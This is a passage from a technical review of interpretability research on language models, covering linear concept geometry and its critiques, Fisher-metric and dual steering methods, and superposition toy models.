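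Park and colleagues were surprised that ordinary Euclidean angles also worked to some extent in LLaMA-2, although the causal ones were clearly better. They suspect that the starting weights or the training procedure favour token vectors that spread about equally in all directions. In Gemma-2B, a small Google model, the causal angles still reflected the meanings of the concepts but the Euclidean ones did not, possibly because Gemma uses the same table of vectors to read tokens in and to predict them. The freedom to change coordinates therefore matters in practice, since plain cosines are somewhat informative in LLaMA-2 but not in Gemma-2B.

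When used as a probe, the French⇒Spanish direction from the word pairs distinguished French from Spanish passages in a sample of about 430 Wikipedia contexts, but the male⇒female direction did not. To test steering, Park and colleagues used 15 prompts that should be followed by "king", such as "Long live the". Adding the male⇒female steering vector raised the log-odds of "queen" over "king" and barely changed the log-odds of "King" over "king". At the highest strength, "queen" became the most likely word after "Long live the", and "king" dropped out of the top five. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the most likely word was "woman", followed by "queen".

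Adding δ at the last layer changes the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by δ·(γ_queen − γ_king) for every prompt, so the 15 prompts are not independent tests of the steering vector. The result is informative because a vector computed from the average of the male⇒female pairs and the covariance matrix changed the log-odds it was meant to change and not the others.

Word pairs also limit which concepts the theory can handle. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) points out that no single token makes "The earth is flat" untruthful. A pair can also stand for more than one concept, because "king" and "queen", for example, differ in gender, first letter and rank in a pack of cards.

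### Categories and hierarchies

"Is an animal" has no natural opposite either. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) extended the theory to such categories in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. Under their stricter definition, a steering vector for "animal" must make animal words more likely relative to other words without changing the relative odds of any two animal words. If it made "dog" more likely relative to "cat", it would partly be a vector for "dog".

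Let g(y) be the whitened vector of token y and ℓ the steering vector for "animal" in the same coordinates. Adding ℓ changes the log-odds of "dog" over "cat" by ℓ·(g(dog) − g(cat)), which must be zero because steering toward "animal" should not favor one animal over another. Every animal word therefore has the same dot product with ℓ. All other words share a lower value, which we can set to zero by choosing the origin. The gap between the two values gives ℓ a natural length. Earlier concept vectors had only a direction, so they couldn't be meaningfully added or subtracted.

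With lengths available, hierarchy becomes a statement about right angles:

ℓ_animal ⊥ (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal)

ℓ_animal ⊥ (ℓ_bird − ℓ_mammal)

The second line holds because making the output more animal-like shouldn't favour birds over mammals. The first line implies that the vector for "mammal" is the vector for "animal" plus a vector perpendicular to it. Park and colleagues also prove that if a model can set the probabilities of k exclusive categories freely, their vectors form the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle for three categories and a tetrahedron for four.

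Park and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2B with categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. They used the 593 noun and 364 verb categories that had at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. They fitted each category's vector on 70% of its words and scored the other 30% on a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for non-members. The held-out members scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the vectors among the tokens, held-out members also scored close to 0. As predicted, the cosine between each parent vector and the child − parent difference was close to 0, but not when they skipped the whitening. The results for LLaMA-3-8B were similar.

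They also checked steering for three pairs of contrasts. The table gives the average change in log-odds over all word pairs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Vector added | Change for the parent contrast | Change for the child contrast |
|---|---|---|
| plant⇒animal | +5.1 (1.2) | mammal⇒reptile: −0.06 (1.2) |
| fluid⇒solid | +9.8 (1.1) | crystal⇒food: +0.38 (1.5) |
| scientist⇒contestant | +14.4 (0.9) | athlete⇒player: −0.15 (1.1) |

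The off-target effects are small on average, but they don't disappear for individual words. A shift of 1.2 in the log-odds multiplies the odds by more than three, so adding the "animal" vector can noticeably favour a particular reptile over a particular mammal. For this test, Park and colleagues also fitted the vectors to the same words they measured, which makes the result look better than it is.

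### Nonsense categories look the same

Golechha and colleagues objected that these right angles and simplices would turn up in almost any data. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an online post, made the same objection more briefly. The critics ran the original code on categories of emotion words and on five nonsense categories, each of about a hundred unrelated things. The plots looked much like the ones for animals. So did plots that used the real animal categories but replaced Gemma's token vectors with random, untrained ones.

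A vocabulary of six tokens, a to f, in six dimensions shows how this can happen. Suppose that whitening has made the six vectors perpendicular, each with length 1. Declare a, b and c to be a category, for no reason at all, and a alone to be a subcategory. Take the average of the members as the category's vector:

ℓ = (a + b + c)/3

ℓ·(a − ℓ) = 1/3 − 3/9 = 0

ℓ·(a − b) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

Both hierarchy relations hold exactly, and they would hold for any other grouping of the six letters. (The first relation requires the division by three, because the sum a + b + c would give 1 − 3 = −2.) The vector ℓ also works as a perfect steering vector, because its dot product is 1/3 with each member and 0 with each non-member, so adding it raises the logits of a, b and c equally without changing the others.

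Gemma-2B has about 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions, so whitening can't make all of its token vectors perpendicular. But the cosine between two random vectors in 2,048 dimensions is typically about 0.02 from zero, so the relations hold approximately for made-up categories too. The simplices are even less surprising, because three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and random points in thousands of dimensions almost never do.

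Park replied that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and that a revised version of the paper included them. Three of the new comparisons are relevant here.

In the first, Park and colleagues replaced each category's parent with a random category. The cosine was then far from 0, which they took as evidence that high dimension alone doesn't explain the right angles. Lee and colleagues consider this contrast largely trivial. If a child vector v and a random parent r are perpendicular, then r·(v − r) = −r·r, which can't be zero. If v and r also have equal length, the cosine is −0.71 whatever the categories mean.

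The second comparison shuffled the token vectors but kept the lists of words, and the right angles remained. Park and colleagues explain this with a calculation much like the six-token example, showing that averages of random vectors satisfy the relation almost exactly whenever the child's words are a subset of the parent's. This confirms a large part of the objection.

In the third and best comparison, Park and colleagues drew a separate 70% sample of words for each category, so the "animal" sample no longer contained every word in the "mammal" sample. With shuffled vectors, the cosine moved to about −0.2, ten times the typical size for random vectors, but with the real vectors it stayed near 0. It can stay near 0 only if the mammals missing from the "animal" sample score about as high on the animal vector as the words in that sample.

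The surviving evidence is therefore mainly about generalisation to new words. In 2,048 dimensions, one can nearly always find a direction on which a hundred words all score alike, even if their category is nonsense. The next ten words of a real category also score the same, which can't be expected of a nonsense category, so words in a real category share a component that the model must have learned. Given this result, the right angles add little evidence and the simplices almost none. In reply, Park shifts the emphasis for simplices too, from the existence of a triangle or tetrahedron to the prediction that each category's tokens should cluster at its corner, and concedes that in practice they are somewhat dispersed.

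The exchange about emotions was less conclusive. The critics found that words for joy scored around zero on the sadness vector and argued that opposites should score below zero. Park pointed out that their plot didn't use a vector for joy. With a joy vector fitted to the critics' own word lists, the cosine between sadness and joy was 0.22. The theory would predict a positive value for two categories with the same parent, since both vectors contain the vector for "emotion". But this also means that the angle between two category vectors can't show whether their meanings are opposite.

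Later work supports the hierarchy but not its explanation. According to *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026), statistics about which words appear near each other are enough to produce the hierarchy, even if concepts aren't exactly perpendicular. The paper predicts that the first principal components separate the broadest branches of a family tree of words, and later components separate progressively finer ones. This pattern appears in both simple word vectors and large language models.

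### Concepts as overlapping regions

Park and colleagues treat a category as a set of words. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* instead describes a category by its attributes, so a bird is something that has feathers, lays eggs and so on. Each attribute m has a direction d_m and a threshold τ_m, and an object with vector v has the attribute if v·d_m ≥ τ_m. Each attribute therefore divides the space in two with a flat boundary, and a concept is the region where all its attributes hold. Adding attributes makes the region smaller, just as there are fewer eagles than birds.

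Any two concepts then have a most general concept below both (their meet) and a most specific concept above both (their join). Mathematicians call such an ordering a lattice. For dog and wolf, the top-ranked terms for the join included "predator", "canine" and "mammal".

The lattice itself is not evidence about language models, because any table of which objects have which attributes produces one. Once the table is fixed, the rest is a standard result, as stated in the proof. Two other claims could have turned out false: that flat boundaries recover the right table, and that the attributes predict which concepts include which others.

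The experiments covered five WordNet domains and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o generated the attributes and labelled which objects had them. The scores are F1 percentages, which combine the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases found.

| Task | Fitted attribute directions | Averages only | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which objects have which attributes | 70–83 | 50–68 | 45–50 |
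| Which concepts include which | 57–77 | 51–67 | 33–51 |

The fitted directions scored higher than the averages in every comparison except the ordering of plants in Mistral-7B, where they scored 57 and the averages scored 61. Physical domains such as animals generally gave better results than events and cognition. A flat boundary can therefore roughly identify many attributes, but even the best score, 77, leaves much of the hierarchy unrecovered. Agreement with GPT-4o's labels is also a weaker test than agreement with human labels would be, because GPT-4o could make the same mistakes as the models being tested.

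### What equal outputs guarantee

The theorem that Marconato and colleagues build on, about two models with identical probabilities, also applies to the token vectors. Under the same conditions, an invertible linear map relates the differences between token vectors in one model to those in the other. If "king" to "queen" and "roi" to "reine" are parallel in one model, they are parallel in the other. The probabilities therefore determine whether the probe and steering directions exist, but not the ordinary angles between them.

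The estimated causal inner product fares better here. If the token vectors of the second model are Aγ + β, their covariance matrix is A Cov(γ) Aᵀ, and for any two concept directions u and v,

(Au)ᵀ (A Cov(γ) Aᵀ)⁻¹ (Av) = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

The matrix A cancels, so both models give the same causal angles. This is a good reason to prefer causal angles to plain cosines. The objection about nonsense categories doesn't weaken it, because a measure can be independent of coordinates and still give right angles for unrelated things.

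Real models' output probabilities are only ever similar, not identical, and similarity guarantees much less about their geometry. Suppose a token has a one-in-a-million probability in every context, and its γ is moved so that its logit always falls by 5. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new outputs is about 0.000004, which would barely affect training. But Cov(γ) gives every token in the vocabulary the same weight, however rare it is in text. Moving the γ of many rare tokens could therefore change the covariance matrix, and with it the causal angles, while the predictions stay almost the same. Comparing the causal angles of models from separate training runs would show how much this matters in practice.

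### The gap between the last layer and the middle

All these theorems depend on an exact formula for how adding δ changes the logits, and that formula exists only for the last layer. The covariance estimate also has no obvious counterpart in earlier layers, since only the last layer multiplies its vectors directly by the table of γ. Park and colleagues call the geometry of the internal layers an important open question.

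Linear methods also tend to work best in the internal layers. Lee and colleagues review studies of sentiment and of making text less toxic, in which probing and steering both peaked in the middle layers and declined towards the end. Probes for places and dates reached a plateau about halfway through the network. Lee and colleagues warn against citing the last-layer theorems to justify such results.

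Two attempts to extend this geometry to earlier layers depend on assumptions that the theorems don't establish. Nguyen and Leng replace word pairs with differences between activations on contrasting prompts. These differences exist at every layer and can express concepts such as truthfulness. Nguyen and Leng assume that each concept is a single direction in some ideal space, and they try two ways of mapping activations to that space. One leaves the activations unchanged, and the other whitens them with the covariance of the token vectors. Whitening applies a last-layer quantity to earlier layers, for which nobody has derived it.

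*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) addresses the restriction to single tokens, which excludes facts such as Babe Ruth being a baseball player. It fits a linear map from the activation for the specific concept at an earlier layer to the activation for the general concept at a later one. A good fit would show that the relation is linearly readable across layers, but not that the two concepts meet at a right angle or that the model uses the relation.

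## How should an activation be moved if distance is measured in output probabilities?

Steering with the causal inner product preserves only the odds of chosen word pairs. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) starts from the broader requirement that two activations count as close when the model gives nearly the same next-token probabilities at both. The best way to steer is then to make the intended change while otherwise disturbing the probabilities as little as possible. The paper's theorems cover the last layer, and other researchers have since applied a weaker version of the idea to the inner layers.

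### Two sets of coordinates for one prediction

Taking the logarithm of the softmax equation gives

log P_λ(y) = λ·γ_y − A(λ), where A(λ) = log Σ_y′ exp(λ·γ_y′)

The function A is the log-normaliser, the number that one subtracts from every logit to make the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the KL divergence between the outputs at λ and λ′ gives

KL(P_λ ‖ P_λ′) = A(λ′) − A(λ) − φ(λ)·(λ′ − λ), where φ(λ) = Σ_y P_λ(y) γ_y

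φ(λ) is the expected unembedding vector, the average of all the token vectors weighted by their probabilities at λ. It is also the gradient of A at λ. The graph of A curves upwards, and the KL divergence is the height of the graph at λ′ above its tangent plane at λ. This kind of gap is called a Bregman divergence.

Park and colleagues call φ the dual coordinate. If the token vectors vary in every direction, each possible φ corresponds to exactly one λ, so either one specifies the prediction. The relation between them is nonlinear, so a straight line in λ is generally a curve in φ.

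### Halfway between a black dog and a white dog

The two kinds of straight line mean different things. MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches captions to images, uses the same softmax equation with image vectors in place of token vectors. Suppose it gives the following (invented) probabilities for two captions:

| Image | "a black dog" | "a white dog" | Halfway in λ | Halfway in φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
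| Black dog | 90% | 1% | 34% | 45.5% |
| White dog | 1% | 90% | 34% | 45.5% |
| Black-and-white dog | 9% | 9% | 32% | 9% |

Averaging two λ vectors averages the logits, so each new probability is proportional to the square root of the product of the old ones. This midpoint behaves like AND, because an image gets a high probability only if it fits both captions. Averaging two φ vectors instead gives the closest distribution the model can produce to a 50:50 mixture of the two original distributions, which behaves like OR because an image gets a high probability if it fits either caption.

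When Park and colleagues ran this experiment on the real MetaCLIP-2, an image of a black-and-white dog was much more probable at the λ midpoint than at either end. They found the same pattern in a language model, using one context that led to "Paris" and another that led to "Berlin". The λ midpoint made both city names less probable and favoured words such as "the" and "called", which could follow either context.

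### A probe vector belongs with the token vectors

The usual way to steer with a probe is to add the probe vector to the context vector λ. For example, suppose the prompt "He is my" has three possible next tokens, with invented vectors (−1, 0) for "father", (1, 0) for "mother" and (2, 1) for "friend". The exact probe for male⇒female is β = γ_mother − γ_father = (2, 0), so steering this way adds a difference between token vectors to a context vector.

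Park and colleagues call this a type mismatch. As with any probe used as a displacement, the result depends on the choice of coordinates. But φ is an average of token vectors, so adding a multiple of β to φ makes sense in any coordinates. Park and colleagues call this dual steering:

φ(λ_new) = φ(λ_old) + tβ

In the example, the two methods give very different results:

| | Start | β added to λ | 0.575β added to φ |
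|---|---|---|---|
| λ | (−1, 2) | (1, 2) | (1, −2) |
| φ | (−0.09, 0.24) | (1.93, 0.95) | (1.06, 0.24) |
| father | 66.5% | 0.6% | 9.0% |
| mother | 9.0% | 4.7% | 66.5% |
| friend | 24.5% | 94.6% | 24.5% |

Both methods make "mother" about seven times as probable as "father", so comparing only those two words wouldn't distinguish the methods. Ordinary steering fails here because "friend" also has a positive first coordinate and gains even more than "mother". Dual steering swaps the probabilities of "father" and "mother" and leaves that of "friend" unchanged.

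The dual path also bends. It passes through λ = (0, −0.43), where "father" and "mother" are equally probable and "friend" still has a probability of 24.5%. A straight line in λ between the same endpoints would pass through (0, 0), where all three words have a probability of 33%. So no fixed vector added to λ could keep the probability of "friend" constant along the whole path.

### What the theorem guarantees

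Suppose the probe gives the exact probability of the concept for every λ: P(concept | λ) = σ(β·λ + b), where the logistic function σ turns log-odds into a probability. Fixing the probe's reading restricts λ to a hyperplane, β·λ = c. By the theorem, dual steering reaches the point on this hyperplane whose output has the smallest KL divergence from the starting output, if such a point exists.

The proof starts from the gradient of KL(P_λ₀ ‖ P_λ) with respect to λ, which is φ(λ) − φ(λ₀). Where the KL divergence is smallest on the hyperplane, this gradient has no component within the hyperplane, so it must be a multiple of β. This part of the argument works for any vector β, whether or not it is a good probe.

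A second assumption turns the smallest total change into the smallest off-target change. The vocabulary must split into word pairs for the concept, such as "father" and "mother", and neutral words, such as "friend". The probability of each word in a pair must then equal the probability of its concept value (male or female) times the probability of the pair's shared content (parent). If the outputs factor in this way, the divergence splits too:

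total KL = (starting probability of all pairs) × (KL for the concept) + (KL for everything else)

The probe assumption makes the concept's probability the same everywhere on the hyperplane, so the first term is constant there and minimising the total KL also minimises the off-target KL. In the example, dual steering has a total KL of 1.15, all of it in the first term. Adding β to λ gives a total of 2.82, with the same 1.15 in the first term and 1.67 off-target.

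Both assumptions hold exactly in the example because it has only one pair, but they are hard to satisfy with a real vocabulary. With a second pair, "dad" and "mom", the factoring assumption would require the odds of "mom" over "dad" to equal the odds of "mother" over "father". Park and colleagues also tested the probe assumption and found that it fails in practice. At the same probe reading, outputs along the dual path typically had a lower concept probability than outputs for ordinary text. In such cases the method still finds the smallest total change for a given probe reading, but that reading may no longer correspond to the intended change in the concept.

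### One small step at a time

Moving φ directly to φ + tβ may be impossible. φ is an average of token vectors, so it must lie among them, which in the example means inside a triangle. Adding β to the starting φ gives (1.91, 0.24), which is outside the triangle, so no set of probabilities has that average.

The algorithm therefore follows the path in small steps. The rate at which φ changes with λ is the covariance matrix of the token vectors, weighted by their current probabilities and written Cov[γ|λ]. Each round does the following:

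1. Compute Cov[γ|λ] for the current λ.
2. Solve (Cov[γ|λ] + αI)v = β for v, where I is the identity matrix and α is a small positive number.
3. Move λ a short, fixed distance in the direction of v.

The rounds repeat until the concept reaches the desired probability. At the start of the example, with α = 0, the solution v points along (1, −2.76). Its positive first coordinate favours "mother" over "father", and its negative second coordinate cancels the gain "friend" would otherwise get.

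The added αI, called regularisation, is needed because the covariance is almost zero when the model is confident. If nearly all the probability is on "father" and "uncle", the token vectors with substantial probability barely vary in the direction from "father" to "mother". Without regularisation, the equation then has no solution or only a very large one. Adding αI makes it solvable, and in directions where the covariance is close to zero, the step is nearly the ordinary Euclidean one. Such steps first spread some probability to other words, after which the covariance can guide the path.

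Step 2 closely resembles the causal inner product, except that the causal inner product uses a covariance that weights every token equally. At λ = 0 all tokens are equally probable, so the two methods give the same direction if neither is regularised. At other values of λ, dual steering gives most weight to the tokens the model is likely to produce.

### Tests on Gemma and MetaCLIP

Park and colleagues tested dual steering at the last layer of Gemma-3-4B, a Google language model. Their concepts were three changes of verb form (such as "maintain" to "maintains") and English⇒French. They used contexts from web text in which the three most probable next words all belonged to one side of the concept and had a combined probability of at least 70%. For MetaCLIP-2, they used concepts such as yellow⇒green in synthetic pictures of shapes, and dog⇒cat and carrot⇒broccoli in photographs.

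At each concept probability that the two methods reached, they compared three off-target measures:

- the total probability of the word or image pairs, which should stay constant
- the KL divergence of the off-target distribution, which treats each pair as one item
- the change in the ranking of those items, with more weight on probable ones

Dual steering did better on all three in the main comparisons. One Gemma prompt ended "what it costs US taxpayers to build and". Partway through, ordinary steering towards the third-person form gave much of the probability to "to", whereas dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". With the caption "a photo of one cat", the top image partway through ordinary steering towards dogs showed both a cat and a dog.

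Ordinary steering leaks probability in this way because, when the added vector is one that reads the concept from φ, it minimises the KL divergence in the opposite direction, KL(P_λ ‖ P_λ₀). That divergence weights the concept term by the total probability of all pairs after steering, so moving probability to unrelated words makes the term smaller.

Ordinary steering does about as well on off-target KL when it happens to keep the total probability of the pairs roughly constant. Park and colleagues often saw this when the steering vector was a difference between average λ vectors, although the ranking of unrelated words could still shift. The type argument may explain this, since a difference between context vectors is the right kind of object to add to a context vector. The case against ordinary steering is therefore strongest for probe vectors and weaker for the differences of means that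 many researchers use.

### A distance for small steps

For a small step δ at the last layer, the KL divergence has a simpler approximate form:

KL(P_λ ‖ P_λ+δ) ≈ ½ δᵀ Cov[γ|λ] δ

The matrix Cov[γ|λ] is the Fisher information, and the rule for measuring steps with it is the Fisher metric. For a step δ, δᵀ Cov[γ|λ] δ is the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. A step that raises every logit equally leaves the probabilities unchanged, so its length is zero. At the start of the "father" example, a small step along β causes more than five times as much KL divergence as the best step that changes the odds of "mother" over "father" by the same amount.

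In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the Fisher metric to limit steering over whole responses. Their method adds a separate vector before the output layer at each position, then adjusts the vectors to raise a reward score while penalising their Fisher length. They prove that for small vectors, the gradient of this penalty matches, to first order, the gradient of the KL divergence for the entire response.

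In a test on 100 prompts with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, Entesari and colleagues measured how far each method moved the next-token probabilities, adding up the KL divergence over each response:

| Method | Reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher penalty | 9.60 | 47.5 |
| No penalty | 9.31 | 162.2 |
| Penalty on Euclidean length | 8.39 | 0.92 |
| Best of 256 unsteered responses | 8.89 | – |

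The Fisher penalty clearly improves on no penalty. It is harder to say whether it beats the Euclidean penalty, because the latter was evidently so strong that it prevented almost any steering. A fairer comparison would vary the strength of each penalty and compare rewards at the same KL divergence.

### Pulling the metric back to inner layers

Most steering takes place at inner layers. Let h be an activation at an inner layer and λ = f(h) the final vector that the remaining layers compute from it. A small step δ in h changes λ by about Jδ, where the Jacobian J is the matrix of rates at which each entry of λ changes with each entry of h. Substituting Jδ into the formula for the last layer gives

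KL ≈ ½ δᵀ G δ, where G = Jᵀ Cov[γ|λ] J

The pullback Fisher metric G measures a small step at an inner layer by how much it changes the output probabilities. A probe β on the final vector becomes q = Jᵀβ at the inner layer, where J is the Jacobian of the map from the inner layer to the final vector. Among small steps that change the probe's value by a given amount, the one that changes the output probabilities least points along G⁻¹q. With regularisation, the direction is (G + αI)⁻¹q.

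An inner layer has no log-normaliser of its own and so no dual coordinate, and the theorem about reaching a distant hyperplane doesn't apply there. The formula for G holds only for small steps, and since J changes as h moves, G should in principle be recomputed along the way.

"Riemannian steering" doesn't always refer to this metric. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) measures distance on a sphere, because the lengths of activations vary little within a layer. Other methods steer along curves fitted to activations. Neither approach derives its geometry from the output probabilities.

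### Does it work at inner layers?

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, measured G at several layers of GPT-2 Small, which has 768-dimensional activations. No rescaled version of the Euclidean metric came close to G. The effective rank of G, the number of directions that mattered to the output, was typically about 18 at layer 3 and 131 at layer 11. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, which have 4,096-dimensional activations, it was between 3 and 6, although they estimated these values from only the top 50 directions.

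They then steered verbs towards three other forms and compared off-target KL divergence at the same concept probability. Each entry below gives the median ratio of the other method's off-target KL to FishBack's, then the share of cases FishBack won. For the two larger models, the entries cover only the early and middle layers.

| Other method | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
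| Difference of means | 1.42 (69%) | 2.22 (69%) | 1.77 (71%) |
| FishBack with the Euclidean metric | 1.30 (80%) | 1.79 (70%) | 2.45 (87%) |
| Best of five rivals in each case | 1.25 (64%) | 1.64 (64%) | 1.49 (67%) |

The gains are moderate, and a plain difference of means still did better in about three cases in ten. All three concepts are verb endings, which are easy to define by word pairs, so the results are only weak evidence about steering honesty or refusal. The optimal direction sometimes made too little progress towards the concept, so Wang and colleagues used a modified version of it, with a fixed angle between the step and q (60 degrees for the larger models).

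At the deepest layers tested in the larger models, about three quarters of the way through, the advantage mostly disappeared. Only 1 of 18 comparisons was statistically significant for Llama-3-8B and 2 of 18 for Qwen3-8B. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a flatter metric, meaning that the most and least sensitive directions differ less. That explanation fits Qwen3-8B better than Llama-3-8B. In Llama-3-8B, the ratio between the highest and lowest sensitivities was about 4,000 at layer 16 and 3,900 at layer 24, yet 10 of 18 comparisons were significant at layer 16. In their theory, the gain also depends on how q is spread over the directions of G, which would have to explain most of the difference between the two layers.

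Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, tested the metric's predictions on 11 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. For small steps, the measured KL divergence closely matched the prediction from G, with a median ratio of 1.000 and a range of 0.948 to 1.224. Picozzi also used G to predict, before steering, how much more the Euclidean direction would disturb the output than the Fisher direction. Across 3,515 measurements, the median ratio of the Fisher direction's measured advantage to its predicted advantage was 0.967. The average ratio fell from 0.92 for the smallest interventions to 0.76 for the largest, as expected of a local approximation.

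This is stronger evidence for the metric than outperforming rival methods would be, because the predictions had no adjustable parameters and could have been wrong by any amount. However, the evidence is about small steering changes. When Picozzi computed an update from four prompts and reused it on eight new ones, the largest requested change was 0.2 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds by only 1.22. The reused updates moved the new prompts in the intended direction on average in all 24 settings, and they disturbed reference texts about 3 to 6 times less than Euclidean updates did.

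The metric can also compare two whole prompts. In *Prompt Geometry*, Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues (2026) pulled it back to the input embeddings of 200 customer messages to an imaginary bank, each with 50 versions that differed by one token. In Qwen3-0.6B, the Euclidean distance between two versions had an average rank correlation of 0.21 with the divergence between their outputs. Adding up Fisher lengths along the straight line between the versions gave a correlation of 0.84. Some of this agreement is expected because the metric comes from the same divergence, but replacing a word is not a small step, so the approximation could easily have failed.

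### Costs and blind spots

Adding an ordinary steering vector takes almost no compute. For an 8-billion-parameter model, Wang and colleagues couldn't construct G, so they estimated its main directions with 140 products of G and a vector, each requiring two partial forward passes and one backward pass. They then kept J fixed for all 30 steps because they found that recomputing it took about 30 times as much compute and was less accurate. The 450 Llama-3-8B cases took 10.8 GPU-hours, or roughly a minute and a half each. Reusable updates like Picozzi's would spread this computation over many prompts, but Picozzi's full calculations fitted on a GPU only for models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

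Regularisation also brings back some of the dependence on coordinates that the Fisher metric was supposed to remove. The term αI adds a small amount of Euclidean metric, which penalises different directions when the axes are stretched. Picozzi measured this on Pythia-410M by changing the coordinates without changing the model's behaviour. Transforming the regularisation term along with everything else gave the same steering direction to within rounding error. Using a fresh αI in the new coordinates typically changed the steering vector by more than its own length. Anyone who reports a regularised Fisher direction therefore needs to state the coordinates and α.

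G as defined here measures only the effect on the next token. An inner activation can also affect later positions through attention, so a step that has zero length under G might still change the text several tokens later. Picozzi's reference texts are a partial check, because the metric came only from the end of each prompt but the disturbance was measured over every token of a continuation. Wang and colleagues measured only the next token, so their results don't show whether the lower off-target KL lasts for a whole response.

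## How many features can share one activation space?

A 2,048-dimensional space has room for at most 2,048 mutually perpendicular directions. A language model probably needs many more features than that, since it can write about tens of thousands of people and places. According to the superposition hypothesis, models fit the extra features in by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. This causes interference, so reading one feature also picks up a little of the other features present.

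### A toy model

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in 2022 by training tiny networks on invented features. Each input x is a list of feature values, and each value is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a shorter vector h and then tries to recover it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. Column W_i of the matrix W is the direction of feature i. Training reduces the squared error of x′, with more weight on the important features.

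In one experiment, the network had five features and two dimensions. When the features were almost always present, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

An even smaller case, two features in one dimension, shows why rarity matters. Suppose each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. The first has importance 1 and the second has importance I. If W = (1, −1), then h = x₁ − x₂, so ReLU(h) recovers the first feature and ReLU(−h) recovers the second. Recovery fails only when both features are present, because they cancel and the network outputs 0 for both.

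| Arrangement | W | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only feature 1 | (1, 0) | I·p |
| Keep only feature 2 | (0, 1) | p |
| Store both | (1, −1) | (1 + I)·p² |

At p = 0.05, storing both features gives the lowest loss if I is between 1/19 and 19. Outside that range, dropping the less important feature and giving the other the whole dimension is better. At p = 0.5, storing both is never better. The best arrangement changes abruptly at these limits. Elhage and colleagues saw similar jumps in trained networks and compare them to phase changes in physics.

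The ReLU is essential here. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate that the best linear readout of h = x₁ − x₂ explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. A poor linear probe score therefore doesn't show that a feature is missing.

### Why polygons appear

Suppose only feature i is present, with strength 1, and b is zero. The output for another feature j is then ReLU(W_j·W_i). The ReLU sets a negative dot product to zero, but a positive one causes an error, so training pushes the directions apart. Three features in a plane end up 120 degrees apart, with cosines of −½, and the network recovers any one of them exactly when it appears alone. If all three are present at equal strength, however, their vectors add up to zero, and no decoder could distinguish that input from one with no features.

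Elhage and colleagues measure how much of a dimension each feature gets with the formula

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i·W_j)²

where Ŵ_i is W_i scaled to length 1. A feature with a dimension to itself has D = 1. In the triangle, D = 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = 2/3. When they trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions at various levels of sparsity, the values clustered at 3/4 (tetrahedra), 2/3 (triangles), 1/2 (opposite pairs), 2/5 (pentagons) and 3/8 (square antiprisms, which are cubes with one face twisted). The 30 dimensions had split into small perpendicular subspaces with one shape in each, so features in different shapes didn't interfere at all.

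These features were independent and equally common, unlike the features of real text. In further experiments, features that always occurred together ended up perpendicular, or side by side if there was no room for that, while features that never occurred together pointed in opposite directions. Elhage and colleagues thought there was a good chance that the neat shapes were partly a quirk of their toy model. Shi and colleagues support this suspicion with a variant whose different loss favours one large group of overlapping features over many small polygons. The effects of rarity and co-occurrence seem more likely to carry over to language models than the polygons do.

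Elhage and colleagues also proposed superposition as an explanation for neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Such neurons are weak evidence for superposition, because two perpendicular features at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons will make each neuron respond to both, even though the features don't overlap. Shi and colleagues also cite networks that develop such neurons despite having enough dimensions to give every feature its own.

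### How bad is the interference?

The cosine between two random unit vectors in d dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. For 2,048 dimensions, that is 0.022. Suppose 20 features are present with strength 1, and we read a different, absent feature by taking the dot product of the activation with its direction. The reading should be 0, but it is a sum of 20 random cosines, with a standard deviation of

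√(20/2,048) ≈ 0.1

If we count a feature as present when its reading exceeds 0.5, a false alarm requires a deviation of about five standard deviations, which happens roughly twice in ten million readings. Even with a million stored features, most texts would cause no false alarms. With 100 features present at once, the noise rises to 0.22, and about 12,000 of the million would exceed the threshold by chance. The number of false alarms therefore depends much more on how many features are present at once than on how many are stored.

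Optimizing the arrangement of feature directions can barely reduce their average overlap below that of random directions. For m unit vectors in d dimensions, the root-mean-square cosine is at least √[(m − d)/(d(m − 1))]. With a million vectors in 2,048 dimensions, this minimum is within about 0.1% of the value for random directions. Training can still help by placing the largest overlaps between features that rarely occur together.

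In a 2025 toy model by Liu and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues review, the interference from an average squared cosine of about 1/d makes the loss fall in proportion to 1/width, an exponent of 1. Liu and colleagues then fitted the losses of open-weight language models and found a fairly close exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. The predicted exponent is one of the few numerical predictions from superposition that researchers have checked on language models. But Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature and examined only the output layer, so their result provides little evidence about the middle layers, where most probing and steering takes place.

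### Storing features and reading them linearly

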